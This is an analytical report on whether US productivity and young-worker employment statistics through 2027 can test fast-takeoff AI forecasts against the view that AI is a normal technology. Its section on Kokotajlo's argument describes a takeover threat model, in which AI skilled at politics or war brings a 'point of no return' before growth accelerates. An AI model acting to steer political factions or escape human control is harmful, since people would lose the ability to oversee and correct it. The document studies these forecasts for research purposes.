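Here σ is the standard deviation of quarterly growth at annual rates, which measures how widely growth varies around its average, and δ is the change in trend. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. The table uses a σ of 2.5 percentage points and counts from the fourth quarter of 2026.

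| Change in trend, points a year | Quarters needed | When BLS would publish the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 196 | November 2075 |
| 1 | 49 | February 2039 |
| 2 | 13 | February 2030 |
| 3 | 6 | May 2028 |
| 3.5 | 4 | November 2027 |
| 5 | 2 | May 2027 |

The time needed to detect a change in productivity growth is inversely proportional to the square of the change's size, so a change half as large takes four times as long to detect. The four quarters of data available before 2028 will be enough to reliably detect only an acceleration of about 3.5 percentage points or more, which would raise productivity growth from around 2 percent a year to more than 5 percent. If trend growth rose by 1 percentage point, the chance of finding a statistically significant change in those quarters would be only about one in eight.

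A σ of 2.5 points is reasonable for recent data. BLS estimates for the seven quarters from the start of 2025 range from −1.8 to 5.2 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If σ is 2.3 instead of 2.5, a 1-point change takes 42 quarters to detect instead of 49, and a 3-point change takes 5 instead of 6. But seven quarters are too few to estimate σ precisely, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 5 points.

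The formula assumes that the old trend is known exactly, but economists have to estimate it from past quarters, which are just as noisy. If they use the 48 quarters from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019 and σ is 2.5, the old trend is too uncertain for them to reliably detect a 1-point change, however long they wait. This uncertainty matters less for large changes. The smallest acceleration that economists can reliably detect with four new quarters rises from 3.5 to about 3.6 points.

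The calculation also assumes that each quarter is independent of the last. A strong quarter often follows a weak one, as in early 2025, and their errors partly cancel. Booms and recessions have the opposite effect because they last several quarters. If the correlation between neighboring quarters were −0.2 and faded over time, detecting a 1-point change would take about 33 quarters. With a correlation of +0.2, it would take about 74.

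The calculation also understates how long detection would take, because it assumes that growth jumps to its new rate at once. An acceleration that added 1 point to growth in the first new quarter, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and 4 in the fourth would average 2.5 points. Four quarters of data would reveal even this rapid acceleration only about half the time. Revisions make detection harder still, because a benchmark error that shifts all four quarters in the same direction does not average out.

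### How large a gap among young workers would be visible

A similar calculation gives the smallest gap the CPS can detect between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs. The survey reaches roughly 4,900 of the 17 million Americans aged 22 to 25 each month. If 70 percent have jobs and half of those jobs are exposed to AI, the survey includes about 1,700 young workers in each group.

By chance alone, a count of n people typically varies by a proportion of about 1/√n. The gap depends on four such counts, since researchers compare two groups at two dates, so the smallest gap they could reliably detect is about

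2.8 × √(4/n)

where 2.8 is again 1.96 + 0.84. With 1,700 people in each count, this is about 0.14, which corresponds to a shortfall of about 13 percent.

Averaging a year of data lowers the threshold only to about 7 percent. The CPS interviews many of the same people in consecutive months, and few of them change occupation between interviews, so a year of data contains only about three times as much information about occupations as a single month. The CPS could easily detect a gap of 19 percent, but it could not reliably detect the gap widening from 15 to 19 percent over the past year. The true thresholds are somewhat higher because the CPS samples neighboring homes together, and neighbors tend to resemble each other.

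The CPS samples too few people in any single occupation to detect anything but very large changes. A typical month's sample includes about 36 young software developers, and that number would have to fall by about half before one month's count differed reliably from another's. Changes in hiring are even harder to detect. If a quarter of young developers are new each year, about nine of the 36 were hired in the past year, or fewer than one a month, so a complete hiring freeze would lower the monthly count of new hires by less than one person.

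Counting new hires across all exposed jobs together works better. Interviewers can follow at most about 3,600 young people from one month to the next, and about 2 percent of them, or 72 people, start an exposed job each month. A total hiring freeze would be obvious within a month or two. A year of data would reliably reveal a smaller decline only if it reached about 17 percent relative to less exposed jobs. This helps explain why the 14 percent decline that Massenkoff and McCrory found was barely statistically significant even with about three years of data.

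### Faster data from private payrolls

ADP's records contain far more young workers. With 300,000 of them, half in exposed jobs, the same formula gives a threshold of about 1.4 percent for a single month. ADP also publishes within weeks, so by the end of 2027 its dashboard should cover most of that year, while the latest American Community Survey data will cover 2026.

The 1.4 percent threshold would be valid only if ADP's clients were a random sample of employers, which they are not. More payroll records would make the random error even smaller but would not remove the difference of about 9 points from the American Community Survey, which is largely unexplained.

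The American Community Survey is slower than the ADP data but represents the whole country. Judging by its confidence interval for 2022 to 2024, it can reliably detect a gap of about 5 points. It is probably best to treat the ADP data as an early warning and wait for the survey to confirm it, which for anything that happens in 2027 means waiting until fall 2028.

Other private data are available even sooner. On September 24, 2026, eight days before the official jobs report for September, Berger reported that job postings on Indeed had risen above their level of a year earlier for the first time in almost four years. But a total count of postings doesn't show the age of the people hired or whether their jobs are exposed to AI, so it can help show whether hiring has slowed in general, but not much else.

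### How long recognition took in the 1990s

US productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 3 percent between 1995 and 2004. With a σ of 2.5 points, the formula implies that an acceleration of 1.5 points takes 22 quarters to detect, so productivity data alone would not have shown the acceleration convincingly until around 2001.

Forecasters did slightly better. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2007) shows that the long-run forecasts economists published at the time hardly rose until about 1999, some four years after the acceleration began. The forecasts closely followed the Kalman filter, a simple statistical rule that moves an estimate a small part of the way toward each new reading. If the rule moves it 5 percent of the way each quarter, a 1.5-point acceleration raises the estimated trend by only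 about 0.3 points after one year and 0.8 points after four. Such small adjustments are sensible because most surprising quarters do not mark the start of a new trend.

BEA did not count business purchases of software as investment until October 1999, and the change raised measured growth in earlier years. Growth during the adoption of AI could also be revised up if statisticians find better ways to measure what firms spend on reorganizing their work.

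*Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2007) showed that economists could have recognized the change sooner by combining productivity data with data on pay and consumption. A lasting rise in productivity should eventually raise workers' pay, and people who expect higher incomes should spend more. The paper estimated that this method would have detected the change within two years, while productivity data alone did not provide enough evidence.

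Pay and consumption may be less reliable signs of permanently higher productivity growth in the case of AI. If machines replace workers, pay can fall behind productivity even when the higher growth is permanent, and labor's share of business output is already at a record low. Consumption could overstate productivity growth, because people whose AI stocks have risen in value can spend more before anyone has become more productive.

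## Whether data published before 2028 can separate the two sides

Forecasters took about four years to recognize the productivity acceleration of the 1990s, and only one more year of data on AI will be available before 2028. Faster and cleaner statistics might not settle the dispute either, because the two sides could expect nearly the same numbers.

### Late data or overlapping predictions

Even if statisticians could measure productivity and employment perfectly and publish the results the same day, data through 2027 might not separate the two sides. Productivity growth of 2 percent in 2027 would not surprise Narayanan and Kapoor or most fast-takeoff forecasters. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint statement of November 2025, the two sides agreed that early 2029 would probably look much like the present, with people still doing most jobs. At the time,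 Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

Suppose the statistics stay as slow and noisy as they are, but fast-takeoff forecasters all predict productivity growth of 6 percent for 2027. Four quarters of data can reliably reveal an acceleration of about 3.5 points, so an ordinary figure in November 2027 would count heavily against their view. The overlap between the two sides' predictions is therefore a bigger obstacle than noise, because even perfect data can't settle a dispute between similar predictions. Noise matters more for the narrower question of whether AI has already added about half a point to productivity growth.

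The shared forecast for 2029 may itself be wrong. It included the claim that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently by then, but Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which Williams reported in November 2026, came more than two years earlier. Whether that counts as independent discovery is debatable, but people who underestimated AI's progress in research may also have underestimated its effect on jobs. The *AI 2027* side also added a qualification to the joint statement in Asterisk. If AI takes a long time to get from matching the best people at many jobs to matching them at nearly all jobs, that side expects it to stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI arrives. In that case, the economic signs could come earlier.

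### Kokotajlo's argument against relying on GDP

Kokotajlo explained why a takeoff might not show up in economic statistics more than four years before *AI 2027*, so he did not invent the explanation to excuse weak data. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, was answering researchers who defined a takeoff by economic growth. Paul Christiano, for example, had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Kokotajlo's argument has five steps:

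1. What matters most about AI risk is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. It could come years before any visible disaster.
2. AI will speed up economic growth only some time after it gains the necessary abilities, because firms have to deploy it widely.
3. A point of no return would also follow from certain abilities after some delay. But these may be different abilities, such as skill at politics or war, and the delay may be shorter.
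4. Nobody has shown that the two sets of abilities will arrive together or that the two delays will be equally long.
5. The point of no return could therefore easily come before growth accelerates.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why growth might come later. To replace workers across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a system that could steer a political faction might be worth running at a million dollars a day. Companies also need years to design products and build factories, but power can change hands faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival powers might keep their best AI off the market. Research might also move so fast that much more powerful systems exist before firms finish deploying the earlier, merely profitable ones. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, annual world growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without an intermediate period of 30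 percent growth.

Most of the argument still works for people who don't think AI is dangerous. If one replaces the point of no return with the automation of AI research, the argument implies that a few laboratories could have AI capable of transforming the economy before national output changes.

Kokotajlo's essay gives no strong reason to expect completely ordinary statistics right up to a takeoff. He says the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates, and explains in the comments that "accelerating" means world growth of around 9 percent a year or more. A takeoff could therefore begin before world growth reaches that rate but after US productivity growth has risen from 2 percent to 4 percent.

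### Objections and replies

Kokotajlo supported the argument with the example of European empires, which already dominated the oceans and much of the Americas by 1700, although world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14 percent a year. At that rate, a population would grow about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and 1000 AD, while the usual estimates for that period are closer to 50-fold. As a modern equivalent, the commenter suggested that US output might double in 15 years and then again in 7, or grow by nearly 5 percent a year and then by about 10 percent. Kokotajlo conceded that the historical case supported the argument less than the essay had claimed.

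Christiano also remained unconvinced, according to Kokotajlo's later review of the essay. Christiano expects companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier kinds of products. Companies could then deploy each generation, and speed up the economy, before a much better one exists.

A more direct objection, which Erdil and Barnett make in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, is that AI able to replace researchers could also do most other jobs. They point out that most of a researcher's work requires more than pure reasoning, including acting on one's own, handling many kinds of information and keeping track of a long project. They argue that replacing workers throughout the economy would be worth far more than replacing researchers alone. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, which summarizes and criticizes their argument, reports that they also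 attribute only about 20 percent of past growth in labor productivity to research and development. If they are right, a company with such a system would give up enormous revenue by keeping it in the laboratory.

One reply is that companies may choose to develop research skills first. Kokotajlo's *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts a year or two in which public models are much worse at other work than they could be, because the best engineers are concentrating on skills that speed up AI research. Firms would also need time to deploy even a system that could do every job. AI could therefore plausibly transform research before it transforms the economy, but the gap would probably last a few years at most. If national productivity was still growing by 2 percent a year five years after laboratories had fully automated AI research, Kokotajlo's argument would be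 a poor explanation. The AI Futures Project would also struggle to use that explanation, because its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

That countdown does not seem to have started. When Epoch AI asked in an October 2026 article whether AI can automate AI research, it answered, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise."

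Another objection is that a view which fits every economic statistic gets no support from any of them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent AI but none about earlier systems. They are criticizing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's theory of what AI systems will want, but the same objection applies to growth forecasts.

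Probability theory makes the complaint precise. Suppose growth can only be ordinary or booming. On any view, the two probabilities must add up to 1:

P(ordinary growth) + P(boom) = 1

If ordinary growth is equally likely on both views, a boom must be too. Anyone who says that ordinary growth is no evidence against a fast takeoff therefore can't later cite a boom as evidence for one. But fast-takeoff forecasters can consistently say that ordinary growth would be slight evidence against their view and a boom would be strong evidence for it. For example, if they put the chance of a boom by the end of 2027 at 10 percent and their critics put it at 0.1 percent, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.999, or about 0.9, for ordinary growth and 0.10 / 0.001, or 100, for a boom.

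The complaint also applies to their critics. If both views predict ordinary growth through 2027, such growth would add almost no support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Fast-takeoff forecasters also make predictions that people can check sooner. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project invited forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up work. These are reasonable tests of the fast-takeoff view, but they don't include GDP or employment.

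### What gradual diffusion allows

Economic data would also be unlikely to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. A productivity boom like that of the late 1990s would fit their view, since they count the internet as a normal technology. So would heavy job losses in a few occupations, since the internet let people book flights without a travel agent.

Even a slump would be consistent with gradual diffusion, since the productivity J-curve starts with a dip. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quotes the growth economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies like the steam engine and the computer may at first reduce output and employment too. Gradual diffusion is therefore compatible with anything from a dip in productivity to growth of 3 or 4 percent, a range that includes nearly every figure BLS is likely to publish in 2027.

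Narayanan and Kapoor make two firmer commitments in the Asterisk statement. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also accept that if somebody builds strong AGI and puts it to use within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Ordinary growth in 2027 can't test either commitment. The two sides said they were working together on measures for telling their predicted futures apart earlier.

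### Possible readings at the end of 2027

The table shows how different results would affect each view. The productivity figure measures growth over the year to the third quarter of 2027, and BLS should publish it that November. The hiring gap is the difference in young people's employment between jobs more and less exposed to AI in the ADP data. The last column covers people who, like Amodei, think AI could soon eliminate many jobs, whether or not it escapes human control.

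| Reading | Fast takeoff | Normal technology | Fast job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth near 2% | Slightly less likely | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| Productivity growth of 3–4% | Hardly any change | Fits a boom like that of the 1990s | Depends on hours worked |
| Productivity growth above 5% | Much more likely if output booms | Much less likely if output booms | Much more likely if hours collapse without a recession |
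| Hiring gap stable | Slightly less likely | Fits | Less likely |
| Hiring gap closing | Slightly less likely | Slightly more likely | Much less likely |
| Losses spreading to older workers, with layoffs | Somewhat more likely | Less likely if many occupations are affected | Much more likely |

Productivity growth near 2 percent would be the least surprising result, and it would not be a sign that AI's effects will arrive suddenly later. As a commenter on Eli Dourado's *Heretical Thoughts on AI* explains, if AI keeps improving while the economy hardly changes, the natural conclusion is that AI can improve gradually without large economic effects, and a sudden jump in its abilities is no more likely than before.

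Productivity growth of 3 to 4 percent would do little to separate the two sides, because it could come from AI, an ordinary boom or chance variation over a few quarters. BLS might also revise it down in 2028.

Productivity growth above 5 percent would be much more informative, but only together with the figures for output and hours. Output growth of 6 percent with hours up 1 percent gives productivity growth of about 5 percent, and so does flat output with hours down 5 percent. In the first case the economy is booming, as *AI 2027* predicts. The second could be the rapid job loss that Amodei warns about or a recession, since productivity also rose sharply in 2009, when firms cut hours faster than output. If the fall in hours came entirely from job losses, about 8 million people would lose work, and unemployment would rise by nearly 5 points if they all looked for new jobs.

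An output boom in 2027 would also surprise people who expect explosive growth eventually. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett's median date for US GDP growth above 5 percent is between 2035 and 2040, and Erdil's is between 2055 and 2060.

The ADP data could test the forecast of fast job loss much better than they can test the other two views. In June 2026, young people's employment in exposed jobs was 11 percent below its November 2022 level. To reach the 50 percent loss Amodei forecast by mid-2030 at a steady pace, it would have to fall by about 13 percent a year. It would then be about 28 percent below the 2022 level at the end of 2027, compared with only about 17 percent if it keeps falling at its recent rate of 4.3 percent a year. ADP has more than enough records to detect that difference. A reading near 17 percent would not refute Amodei's forecast, because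 the losses could accelerate later, but they would then have to average more than 13 percent a year.

A closing gap would be strong evidence against fast job loss only if exposed jobs recovered. Suppose young people still hold 89 exposed jobs for every 100 they held in 2022, but a recession cuts the figure for less exposed jobs from 110 to 95. The gap then shrinks from 19 percent to 6 percent, even though young people hold no more exposed jobs than before.

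A gap among people in their late twenties would prove little, because one will appear anyway as today's beginners age. If layoffs of 40-year-olds rose in exposed jobs while other jobs held steady, that would be much harder to explain without AI. It would be strong evidence for fast job loss and would suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades is too long. It would be weaker evidence for a fast takeoff, because a system can replace accountants without being able to improve itself. But if Erdil and Barnett are right that replacing researchers takes much the same abilities as replacing other workers, widespread layoffs of experienced staff would suggest that AI was getting closer to improving itself.

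Total employment could look normal even if AI progress were rapid. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast 6 percent unemployment in 2030 under rapid progress, a rate that a mild recession could also produce. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* puts labor force participation in 2030 under rapid progress at 54.7 to 62.3 percent. The top of that range is only 0.3 points below the 2025 rate, so steady participation through 2027 would be weak evidence about how fast AI is improving.

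### A worked update

These probabilities are illustrative, and neither side has endorsed them. Suppose that if AI spreads gradually, productivity growth averages 2.1 percent. Growth in a single quarter has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the average of four quarters has a standard deviation of 2.5 / √4, or 1.25 points. Suppose also that if a fast takeoff is coming, there is a 90 percent chance it has not affected the statistics by the third quarter of 2027, in which case growth looks the same as it would if AI were spreading gradually. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, growth averages 6 percent, with the same standard deviation.

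A bell curve then gives the probability of each reading. Growth exceeds 5 percent by chance about 1.0 percent of the time under gradual diffusion, and about 79 percent of the time if the takeoff has reached the statistics. Under the fast-takeoff view, the probability of such a reading is therefore 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 79, or about 8.8 percent. The last column of the table shows what someone who began with even odds should believe after each reading.

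| Productivity growth over the year | Probability if a fast takeoff is coming | Probability if diffusion is gradual | Likelihood ratio | Updated probability of a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 68.9% | 76.4% | 0.90 | 47% |
| 3% to 5% | 22.3% | 22.6% | 0.99 | 50% |
| Above 5% | 8.8% | 1.0% | About 9 | 90% |

Growth of 3 to 5 percent has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, because a takeoff that has reached the statistics would produce it about as often as noise would. The ratio rises steeply for more extreme readings. Growth of exactly 7 percent would have a ratio of about 160, but that number is unreliable because recessions and pandemics cause extreme readings more often than a bell curve predicts.

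In the same example, the overlap between the two sides' predictions matters much more than the noise in the data. With perfect data, an ordinary reading would still have a ratio of 0.90, because in 90 percent of cases a coming takeoff would not have affected productivity yet. But if fast-takeoff forecasters were certain of 6 percent growth by 2027, even the noisy data would be decisive, because a reading below 3 percent would be more than 90 times as likely under gradual diffusion as under a fast takeoff.

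Someone who takes the dates in *AI 2027* more seriously might put the chance that a takeoff shows up by late 2027 at 30 percent instead of 10. A reading below 3 percent would then have a ratio of 0.70 and lower the probability of a fast takeoff from 50 to 41 percent. A reading above 5 percent would have a ratio of about 24. With the original 10 percent and even odds between the two views, the chance of a reading above 5 percent is about one in twenty.
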